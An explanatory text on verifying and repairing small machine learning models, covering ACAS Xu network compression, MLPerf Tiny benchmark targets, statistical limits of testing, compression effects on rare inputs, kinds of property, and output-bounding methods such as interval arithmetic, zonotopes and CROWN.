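# Verifying and Repairing Small Machine Learning Models

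## Small models and the work they do

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose constants, called parameters, a computer has adjusted to fit examples. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters, but many working systems need far fewer. The detector that wakes a smart speaker, the model that scores a loan application and the controller of a prosthetic hand can each work with between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand.

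Verification and repair become practical when models are small. Verification automatically either proves that a model has a stated property for every input in a range or finds an input for which the property fails. Repair changes a model that fails so that it satisfies the property, while preserving its other behaviour as far as possible. Both matter most where a wrong output can hurt someone, and small models are already used in some of these settings.

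### How a learned model computes

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. The most common nonlinear function in verified networks is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Older networks often use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which smoothly maps any input x to a value between 0 and 1.

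*Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024) uses an example from a lecture course to show that a whole network can fit into about a dozen lines of code. The network has two inputs, two layers of two ReLU units each, and two outputs, which makes 18 parameters. From inputs a and b, the first unit computes −0.31a + 0.99b − 0.63, and the second computes −1.25a − 0.64b + 1.88. When a and b are both 1, the sums are 0.05 and −0.01, and the ReLU turns the negative one into zero. The later layers apply their own weights in the same way, and the two outputs are about 0.46 and −0.42.

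Training sets a model's weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures the model's average error over the training set, a collection of examples with known answers. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which contains examples kept out of training. This accuracy is also an average, and it covers only the inputs in the test set.

A property, or specification, is a statement that every input in a given set produces an output in a given set. For Urban's network, one such property might be that the last output is never positive when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The input (1, 1) satisfies this, with an output of −0.42, but (0, 0) gives about 3.14 and is therefore a counterexample. A weaker property, that the same output always stays below 30 on that range, is true, but no finite number of test inputs could prove it, so a verifier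 has to cover the whole range at once. When a verifier finds counterexamples, the simplest repair is to retrain the model with them included. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) presents a program that combines training, verification and this method of repair.

Other kinds of model are just as common at this scale. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, follows the matching branch, and ends at a leaf that stores the answer. A tree ensemble combines the answers of many trees. In a boosted ensemble, training adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier trees. Kernel models, such as support vector machines, compute their output by comparing the input with stored training examples.

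### What counts as small

ACAS Xu is an airborne collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) stores its decision logic in networks with six hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 45 ReLU units each. With five inputs and five outputs, each network has 10,850 weights and biases. A boosted ensemble of 100 trees, each six splits deep, is about as large, because each tree has at most 63 thresholds and 64 leaf values, for a total of at most 12,700 numbers. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) uses a network with 38,600 parameters to pick out spoken words on a microcontroller, the cheap single-chip computer inside many appliances.

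For language models, however, "small" commonly means one to ten billion parameters, and sometimes more. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, chose GPT-OSS 20B, which has 21 billion parameters, for its entry-level test of language-model training. The largest model in the same suite, DeepSeek V3, has 671 billion. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so DeepSeek V3, an open model, can only suggest how large frontier models are.

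| Model | Parameters | Multiple of one ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu advisory network | about 11,000 | 1 |
| Boosted ensemble, 100 trees, six splits deep | up to 12,700 | about 1 |
| Keyword spotter on a microcontroller | 38,600 | 3.5 |
| "Small" language model, lower end | 1 billion | about 90,000 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | about 1.9 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | about 61 million |

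Size matters because the time needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with the number of units in a network. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing which of the two happens at every unit turns the whole network into a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But the 270 units of one ACAS Xu network allow 2^270 combinations, roughly 10^81. An exact verifier succeeds only by ruling out nearly all of them in large groups, and in the worst case each additional unit doubles the work. A language model with a billion parameters can have more than a hundred thousand nonlinear units, and it applies them again to each token of text. It also multiplies computed quantities by one another, so fixing the state of each unit would not leave a linear formula. Exact verification of such a model is far out of reach, even though the model is small compared with a frontier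 system.

For the same reason, no fixed parameter count separates small models from large ones. The limit depends on the type of model, the number of nonlinear units and the property in question. A model that runs on cheap hardware is not necessarily small either. Killian (2026), in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*, describes a model that fits on a very cheap chip but is about 2,600 times the size of an ACAS Xu network.

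### Compressing the ACAS Xu tables

Small models matter because they can meet the needs of an application. A model has industry-standard performance when its accuracy, speed and memory use meet the application's target, even if a larger model would score higher. The ACAS Xu networks are a good test of this idea because their developers could compare them with a much larger representation of the same decisions.

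The designers of ACAS Xu treated an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to earlier choices, to score every action in every situation. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, so a grid of 120 million situations has 600 million scores. The table took up more than 2 GB even after the engineers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so they wanted something under 120 MB that could run on existing ones.

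In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced the table with one network of about 600,000 parameters, which occupies 2.4 MB. When trained on ordinary squared error, the network gave accurate scores but reproduced only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turning advisories, because the best two actions often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. The researchers then put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the best action's score or raised another action's score, and agreement on turns rose to between 90 and 94 percent. The network's preferred advisory differed from the table's in about 2 percent of situations over the whole grid.

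In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the neural network did slightly better than the table it was compressed from. The probability of a near mid-air collision fell from 1.55 to 1.27 per 10,000 encounters, and alerts and reversals of advice also became rarer. The improvement was possible because the table returns the scores of the nearest grid point, while the network's scores vary smoothly between grid points, so it alerts a little sooner in some encounters. The researchers warned that their encounters concentrated on near misses, so the drop in alerts might not carry over to ordinary traffic.

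This version missed the speed target because computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking one up. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so only one has to run in any situation. These are the 11,000-parameter networks. Together they need about as much memory as the single network did, and they run 3 percent faster than the table.

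The designers had by then revised the table, and in simulation the new networks at first produced 25 percent more near collisions than the revised version, although plots of their advisories looked much like the table's. The researchers found two causes. A penalty in the table created sharp jumps in the scores, which a small continuous function fits badly, and training had ignored some adjustments that the full system makes to the scores before it acts on them. After correcting both, the researchers compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. The networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, and the table had 1.47. The networks gave alerts in 65 percent of encounters and the table in 67 percent. Reversals occurred in 3.1 percent of encounters with the networks and 2.7 percent with the table.

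The difference in near collisions is too small to count as an improvement. The result supports the claim that networks about a thousandth the size of the table can match it on the measures its designers cared about, with modestly more reversals. These results come from simulation, and Julian and colleagues point out that testing millions of simulated states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state. *Reluplex* (2017) made the networks a standard test case for verification, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) later analysed complete encounters and found the compression unsafe.

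### The MLPerf Tiny targets

Aircraft are an unusual market. The MLPerf Tiny benchmark covers more ordinary devices, and more than 50 organisations from industry and academia helped to develop it. Banbury and colleagues set out four tasks, each with a reference model and a minimum score. These scores are a convenient record of what an industry regards as adequate.

| Task | Size of model file | Score of reference model | Target |
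|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise ten spoken words | 52.5 KB | 91.6% | 90% |
| Detect a person in an image | 325 KB | about 86% | 80% |
| Sort small images into ten classes | 96 KB | 86.5% | 85% |
| Detect abnormal machine sounds | 270 KB | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Each score in the last row is an area under a curve, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen abnormal sound as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The word recogniser must also label all other audio as "unknown" or "silence".

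These targets have not changed since 2021. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists the same four for version 1.3, along with a new test in which a device listens for a wake word in continuous audio. The recording lasts 20 minutes and contains the wake word, "Marvin," 50 times among music, speech and traffic noise. MLCommons counts a detection only if it comes within a second of the word's end. It allows up to eight false alarms and eight misses, so a device can pass while missing almost one in six of the wake words.

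The time and energy needed to reach the targets have changed. In the benchmark's closed division, every entrant runs the same model, so entrants compete on speed and energy. MLCommons (2025) published 70 results for version 1.3. The chip maker STMicroelectronics, one of the four submitters, reported in *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) that a general-purpose microcontroller ran the word recogniser more than 48 times per second. Version 1.4 followed on 7 July 2026, and the French chip designer ASYGN (2026) announced that each run of the person detector used 22.2 millionths of a joule. The company calculates that a coin cell would last more than three years at one image per second. That is correct for the model alone, which would drain the cell in about 3.4 years, but it leaves very little energy for a camera or anything else.

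The benchmark has a weakness as evidence that small models suffice, because the reference models were bound to pass. Banbury and colleagues set each target slightly below the reference model's score, to allow for rounding when different chips store the weights with fewer digits. Their choice of tasks and models still reflects what a large group of manufacturers and researchers considered representative, and products on these chips face the same limits on memory and power. But a doorbell maker would have to decide separately whether a score of 80 percent is good enough for its product.

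### Trees and tabular data

Businesses and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and columns for age, income or blood pressure. Boosted tree ensembles have long been a common default for such data. They train quickly on an ordinary computer, cope well with columns on very different scales, and are often about as accurate as neural networks. Which of the two is more accurate depends on the data set, its size and the amount of tuning, so a developer who picks a small ensemble may lose little or no accuracy.

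Decision trees suit some tabular data better than others. Julian and colleagues also tried them on the ACAS Xu scores. Trees of up to 100 MB still gave a different advisory from the table's in more than 6 percent of situations, three times the rate of the 2.4 MB network. These were single trees rather than ensembles, and the data were unusual in consisting of 120 million noise-free points from a mostly smooth function. A tree approximates a smooth slope with flat steps and needs many of them to do it well. Datasets of customer or patient records are noisier and far smaller, and the steps are much less of a handicap there.

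### Where small models fall short

Every task described so far has a short list of possible outputs and takes its inputs from a narrow source, such as one microphone or a fixed set of flight measurements. Small models perform poorly when either condition is missing. Answering arbitrary questions, writing a program or summarising a contract requires broad knowledge, which a few hundred thousand parameters cannot hold. Exact verification is not possible for the language models that do these tasks well.

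Small models can handle some vision tasks but not others. A 96 KB network can sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes and meet its accuracy target of 85 percent, although much larger networks exceed 99 percent on the same classes. No model of that size does an acceptable job of describing an arbitrary photograph or finding every hazard in a street scene.

Designers often combine small and large models. *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models*, an overview on the personal website derekmolloy.ie, describes the usual arrangement in 2026 as a hybrid in which a local model handles routine, urgent or private work and passes hard or rare cases to a larger one. In such a system, a proof about the local model covers only the cases that model handles itself.

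## Why an accurate small model still needs checking, and what is checked

A small model can meet its accuracy target and still fail on an input that matters. The case for further checking rests on four premises: the model will receive inputs that nobody tested; a low average error does not limit the worst error; in some applications, a single bad output is enough to cause harm; and being small does not remove any of these problems. The first three have exceptions, and where one does not hold, ordinary testing may be enough.

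### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for almost any model that takes measurements as inputs. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a test set of any size leaves nearly all their combinations untried. The premise can fail for tabular data. A loan model with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible combinations, so its developer can run every one, which amounts to a proof.

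Three ReLU units are enough to show how a low average error can hide a large one. Suppose that the correct output is 0 for every input x between 0 and 1, and that a network computes

10,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

Suppose a small model should output 0 for every x from 0 to 1. Its output is 0 except between x = 0.500 and x = 0.502, where it rises to 10 at 0.501 and falls back. The average error over the whole range is 0.01, a thousandth of the worst error. A hundred random tests would miss the spike about 82 percent of the time.

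Training rarely produces weights this extreme, but a trained network's worst error can still be far above its average. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) examines networks that compute settings for a power grid. Their violations of the grid's physical limits were small when averaged over the test set. The researchers then wrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it to find the worst violation anywhere in the input range. This violation was on average 255 times the test-set average and 6.7 times the worst violation among all the training and test samples, with the second ratio reaching up to 32.7 in individual cases. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that statistical sampling also missed the worst violations in networks with three hidden layers.

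How much one bad output matters depends on the application. If a smart speaker misses its wake word, the user can repeat it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that estimates customers' ages at a self-checkout. If the software mistakes an adult for a minor, a shop assistant has to check the customer's age, but the more serious error is mistaking a minor for an adult, because the shop may then break the law. For life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the usual target at a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours. Verification takes a lot of computing time, so Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, recommend it for safety-critical and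 security-critical uses and less computationally demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere.

The spike also supports the fourth premise, because a network with only three units produced it. Small size makes faults easier to find or rule out, but does not prevent them.

### What failure-free tests establish

Random testing can show that a model's failure rate is below a modest limit. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive. If a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, after a run with no failures. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Three thousand tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate below one in a thousand, while supporting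 a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion.

For any confidence c, the exact number of tests is n = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p). Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use this formula to plan tests at 95 percent confidence. They round up to 60 tests for a failure rate below 5 percent, 600 for 0.5 percent and 1,500 for 0.2 percent. Even some safety systems have targets that are practical to test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The formula gives about 46,000 tests for 99 percent confidence in that target.

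Aircraft controls are much harder to test against their reliability targets. A flight control system may process ten inputs per second, so a failure probability of 10^−9 over ten hours allows only 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system this reliable would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. This is less of an obstacle to testing a small model, because a computer can run it far faster than real time. At a million tests per second, the roughly 10^15 failure-free tests needed for 95 percent confidence would take about 34 years on one machine and less than two weeks on a thousand machines.

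Even with faster computers, someone must know the correct answer for each test, or at least be able to recognise a wrong one. The tests must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, because the limit of 3/n holds only for the distribution sampled. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that a measured failure rate depends on how often critical events occur among the inputs, which developers generally do not know. Tests that resemble one another add little information, as when a thousand consecutive frames from one camera are nearly the same image.

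Even a fair sample gives weaker limits for the groups within it. The largest test that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues simulate has 1,500 minors, with 250 for each year of age from 12 to 17. If the software recognises all of them as minors, the overall limit is 0.2 percent. But the limit for the 250 seventeen-year-olds, who are the easiest to mistake for adults, is 3/250, or 1.2 percent. The researchers treat the formula as a rule of thumb because it assumes that everyone in the sample is equally likely to cause a failure.

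### Testing on a grid

If a small model has only one input, a developer can check it without random sampling by running it on a regular grid that spans the input range. Running a thousand evenly spaced values takes a fraction of a second, and a plot of the outputs will reveal most faults.

Testing every combination of 100 values for each of five inputs takes 100^5, or ten billion, tests. A fast computer running a million tests per second could finish them in under three hours. Ten inputs would need 10^20 tests, which would take about three million years at the same speed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and allowing only two values for each gives about 10^925 combinations.

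A grid also leaves gaps between its points. A grid with points at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on misses the spike in the three-unit network. Checking the grid points proves something about the gaps only when there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verification method that relies on such a limit, the Lipschitz constant L. If no input changes by more than d, the output changes by at most L × d. With one input and a spacing of s, every point is within s/2 of a grid point, so no output can exceed the largest grid output by more than L × s/2.

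The spike has a slope of 10,000, so bounding the output to within 0.1 would take a grid spacing of 0.00002, or 50,000 points. With five inputs and the same L, it would take about 3 × 10^23 points. A developer also has to derive L from the network's weights, which is already a form of verification.

### What compression does to rare inputs

Developers make many small models by compressing larger ones, either by pruning, which removes weights or whole units, or by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer digits. Both methods often leave average accuracy almost unchanged, so experiments on compressed models show how much a model's behaviour can change with little effect on its average accuracy. Most of these experiments started with networks of millions of parameters, so their results are only indirect evidence about models with a few thousand.

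Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared their accuracy class by class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 percent, but the change in accuracy for 170 classes differed significantly from the overall change. At 90 percent pruning, overall accuracy was 72.6 percent and 637 classes differed in this way. The classes that lost accuracy lost far more, on average, than the others gained. Quantisation to 8-bit integers had a smaller effect, with an overall accuracy of 76.5 percent and 119 such classes.

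Pruning has a similar effect on the recognition of rare diseases. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned two networks for reading chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, using four methods and removing up to 95 percent of the weights. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no finding but only 88 of its rarest condition. Under every method, scores for rare conditions generally fell sooner and further than those for common ones. The researchers suggest that networks learn several overlapping ways to recognise a common condition and fewer for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something needed to recognise the rare one.

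The smaller of these networks started with 8 million parameters, so at 95 percent pruning it kept about 400,000, which is close to the size of models that run on microcontrollers. The most successful method, SNIP, chose which weights to remove before the final training. Two of the other methods pruned after training without retraining, so the order of the steps may explain part of SNIP's advantage.

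Quantisation can reduce robustness, the ability to give correct answers when the input is noisy or distorted. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, stored the weights of several image classifiers in 4 bits. One of them, DeiT-s, lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images but 5.6 points on images with severely altered contrast. Another, ResNet-50, lost almost nothing in either case. However, its file shrank by only 7 percent, compared with 69 percent for DeiT-s, so most of its weights evidently kept their original precision. The result is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-50 withstands quantisation.

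Results from 2025 are more favourable to compression. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) applied 15 combinations of pruning, quantisation and weight sharing to three networks. On distorted images from ten classes, 31 of the 45 compressed networks had error rates no higher than the originals'. Many combinations included extra training, which may account for some of the improvement, since the best compressed networks also beat their originals on clean images. The worst network, an 8-bit ResNet-50, had twice the original's error rate on distorted images. Its accuracy on clean images had also dropped from 88 to 63 percent, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

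Compression can also affect some groups of people more than others. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that compressing a family of speech recognisers added errors mainly for groups that the models already served poorly. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) calls the general effect of compression on bias an open question, but cites two comparisons of language models in which pruning was riskier than quantisation, as in the ImageNet results.

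There is less evidence from truly small networks. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) found that pruning a three-layer digit recogniser did not make it significantly more sensitive to hardware faults that set weights to zero, although results varied widely between runs. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) experimented on MLPerf Tiny models and argue in *Breaking TinyML* that earlier tests may have made 8-bit models look more robust than they are. Developers therefore need to check the compressed model itself, since good results for the original may not hold after compression.

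### Kinds of property

Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the two parts of a property its precondition, which selects the inputs, and its postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. In the table below, f is the model, xⱼ is the jth number in the input x, and ε and δ are tolerances the developer chooses.

| Property | Inputs covered | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound | Every x in a set X | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | A robot-arm network's output stays within a safe range |
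| Local robustness | Every x′ near a fixed x, with −ε ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ ε for all j | The highest-scoring class at x′ is the correct class of x | Slight noise does not change the word recognised |
| Monotonicity | Every pair x, x′ that differ only in one input, with x′ᵢ > xᵢ | f(x′) ≤ f(x), or the reverse for a rising output | More insulin never raises a glucose forecast |
| Individual fairness | Every pair x, x′ with a different protected attribute and all other inputs within ε | −δ ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ δ | Changing only an applicant's sex barely changes the credit score |
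| Equivalence | Every x in a set X | −δ ≤ g(x) − f(x) ≤ δ | A compressed model g gives nearly the same score as the original f |

Output bounds can also compare one output with another. For example, *Reluplex* proved that the ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close enough and on a collision course.

Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of a chosen input. Proving it for 10,000 test images covers 10,000 small regions but not the space between them. What a proof covers also depends on how the neighbourhood is defined. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the classifier's output from a red traffic light to a green one. The table's definition allows a small change to every pixel, so it might exclude this input. A different definition would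 allow large changes to a few pixels.

An accurate glucose forecaster can violate monotonicity because of a pattern in its training data. People with diabetes often take insulin with meals, so glucose may rise after a dose even though insulin lowers it. *PMB-NN* (2026) tests for this fault by adding 0.5 to 2 units of active insulin to the inputs at points in the test set and checking whether the forecast falls or stays the same. This test covers only the cases tried, whereas a proof would cover every pair of inputs in the range. Checking monotonicity or individual fairness requires comparing two runs of the model. A verifier can do this by treating two copies of a network as one larger network, but that doubles the number of nonlinear units.

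Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, distinguish individual fairness from group fairness, which requires the people who receive each decision to reflect the make-up of the population. Group fairness depends on who applies, so a developer cannot establish it from the model alone. Individual fairness also has a gap, because a credit model that ignores an applicant's sex satisfies the definition in the table even if it relies heavily on an occupation that few women hold.

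Equivalence is stricter than equal accuracy, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantising language models flipped 5 to 13.6 percent of answers between right and wrong, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. Guidotti (2021), in *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, reports that pruned networks kept comparable accuracy and robustness and were much easier to verify, especially when whole units were removed. But Guidotti had not established a formal relation between the pruned networks and their originals, so a proof about one did not apply to the other. Equivalence would provide that relation within the tolerance δ, but an equivalent model would also keep the original's faults.

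### Writing the property, and getting it wrong

Someone who understands the application has to write the property, because the training data alone do not show which outputs would be dangerous. An engineer knows a motor's limits, for example, and a physician knows that insulin lowers blood glucose. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) does this for a glucose predictor trained on data from 30 simulated patients. The researchers wrote safety requirements, translated eight of them into ranges for the network's inputs and outputs, and checked these formally. They limited the network to eight units in each of its first two layers because larger networks are harder to verify.

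A local robustness property takes less expertise to write because it needs only a labelled example and a value for ε. This may help explain why such properties are so common in verification research.

Some tasks cannot be fully specified. A developer would like to require that every image of a pedestrian produces the output "pedestrian", but a verifier needs the precondition as a formula about pixel values. Pedestrians can be in shadow, half hidden behind a parked car or in costume, and nobody can write a formula that covers every image of one. A program that could recognise all those images would already do the network's job. Traffic signs are similarly hard to specify.

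For such tasks, developers can still verify partial properties, such as robustness around particular images, and use statistical testing for the rest. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign recogniser that may miss at most 0.2 percent of signs. Developers can claim with 99.99 percent confidence that it meets this limit only if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 representative images.

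A verifier checks the property exactly as written, so a mistake in the property can make a proof worthless. The property may be too weak. For example, the two ACAS Xu properties above concern single advisories, but the 2022 analysis that found the compression unsafe examined complete encounters, in which each advisory affects the next situation. In the extreme case, a mistaken unit of measurement might produce a precondition that no input satisfies, so any requirement holds trivially and the verifier reports success.

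A property can also specify the wrong output. Local robustness depends on the label of the chosen input, which may be wrong. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 ImageNet photographs. The participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the photographs whose usual prediction changed under pruning, and for 9 percent of the others. A network that classifies a mislabelled photograph correctly violates the robustness property based on that label, and repair would train it to give the wrong answer. Before changing the model, developers should therefore show the counterexample to someone who can judge whether the model or the property is wrong.

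## Proving a property by bounding the outputs

A verifier can calculate a range that is certain to contain every output the model can produce. If that range lies within the property's limits, the property holds for every input, including those that tests would leave untried. The calculated range is usually wider than the true one, and most research on this kind of verification aims to narrow it without making the calculation too slow.

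### Soundness and abstraction

An abstraction is a simpler stand-in for the model whose possible outputs include all of the model's outputs. Suppose a property requires every output to be at most 10. If the abstraction never exceeds 8, neither does the model, and the property holds. If the abstraction can reach 12, the property may or may not hold, because the model's highest output could be 12 or only 7. An input that violates the property in the abstraction but not in the model is a spurious counterexample.

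A sound verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. Abstraction gives soundness because the set of outputs it computes includes every output the model can produce. That set may also include outputs the model cannot produce, so the verifier may fail to prove a true property. Such a verifier is incomplete, because a complete verifier always determines whether the property holds if it has enough time.

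Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an unsound entrant, SobolBox, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It runs a network on many sample inputs, then uses numerical optimisation to search for the highest and lowest outputs. The range it finds lies inside the true range rather than enclosing it. If the search misses a narrow spike in the output, SobolBox can therefore report a false property as proved. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

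### Interval arithmetic on a two-unit network

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how bounding works and where it falls short. The input z lies between −2 and 2, and the network computes

h1 = ReLU(z), h2 = ReLU(z − 1), f = h1 − 2·h2.

When z is negative, both units output zero and so does the network. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and f = z. Above 1, both are active, and f = z − 2(z − 1) = 2 − z. The output rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1, then falls to 0 at z = 2. Its true maximum is 1, so the property "f is at most 1.2" holds.

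Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the calculation with its lowest and highest possible values:

1. Since z is between −2 and 2, h1 is between 0 and 2.
2. Since z − 1 is between −3 and 1, h2 is between 0 and 1.
3. The output is largest when h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, which gives 2. It is smallest when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, which gives −2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too high to prove that f is at most 1.2. It combines two values that never occur together, because h1 reaches 2 only at z = 2, where h2 is 1. Intervals lose the connection between quantities because they record each range separately. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates the problem with the points where x = y and both lie between 0 and 1. These points form a diagonal line, but the smallest intervals containing them cover the whole square.

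### Straight lines in place of the ReLU

A verifier can keep some of the connection between h1 and h2 by expressing both in terms of z. To do this, it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Let x be the input of a unit, with lowest value l and highest value u. If l is at least 0, the output is x, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0, so neither case needs an approximation.

A unit is unstable when l is negative and u is positive, because the ReLU then bends within the range. The straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) never falls below it, so

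ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 never rises above it, so ReLU(x) ≥ ax.

Both units in the example are unstable. For the first, l = −2 and u = 2, which gives h1 ≤ (z + 2)/2. The second has the lower line h2 ≥ a(z − 1). Because the network subtracts h2, an upper bound on f needs a lower bound on h2:

f ≤ (z + 2)/2 − 2a(z − 1) = (1/2 − 2a)z + 1 + 2a.

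The right-hand side is a straight line in z, so it is highest at one end of the input range. It equals 6a at z = −2 and 2 − 2a at z = 2, and the bound on f is the larger of these two numbers. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 2, and a slope of 1 gives 6. The best choice is a = 1/4, which makes both values 1.5. This improves on the interval bound but is still above 1.2, so it does not prove the property.

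For networks with more layers, the verifier repeats this substitution, working backwards from the output and replacing each unit with one of its two lines until only the network's inputs remain. To find an upper bound, it uses a unit's upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, use this rule to explain why the slope of a lower line can affect the upper bound on the output, as it does for h2.

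The verifier also needs l and u for every unit before it can draw the lines. It can get them by treating each unit's input as the network's output and bounding that first. Wide ranges in early layers make more of the later units unstable and move their lines further from the ReLU, so the bounds tend to get looser with depth. The calculation is still fast. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), one backward pass takes about as long as the pass that computes gradients during training.

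Some properties compare two outputs, such as the scores of two ACAS Xu advisories. Bounding each output separately would ignore how they are related, so Luna, the program that LeCates and Wu describe, adds a final layer to compute their difference and then bounds that difference directly.

### Zonotopes, CROWN and optimised slopes

Zonotopes keep track of connections in another way. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, z = 2e₁. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover the error of its approximation, giving

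h1 = 0.5 + e₁ + 0.5e₂ and h2 = 0.125 + 0.5e₁ + 0.375e₃.

Subtracting twice h2 from h1 cancels e₁ and leaves f = 0.25 + 0.5e₂ − 0.75e₃. The output therefore lies between −1 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic cannot make this cancellation because it does not record that both units depend on the same z.

The upper bound matches the best one from straight lines because the zonotope's lower line for h2 happens to have the best slope, 1/4. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a zonotope encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, so the lower line must have the upper line's slope, u/(u − l). For h2 that slope is 1/(1 + 3), or 1/4.

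CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), removes the requirement that the lines be parallel. It sets the lower line's slope to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between that line and the ReLU. On two large image classifiers, CROWN proved robustness to changes 19 to 26 percent larger, on average, than a method with parallel lines could, but took roughly twice as long.

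The rule sets each unit's slope separately, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. In the example, the rule gives h2 a slope of 0 because 1 is smaller than 3, and the bound returns to 2.

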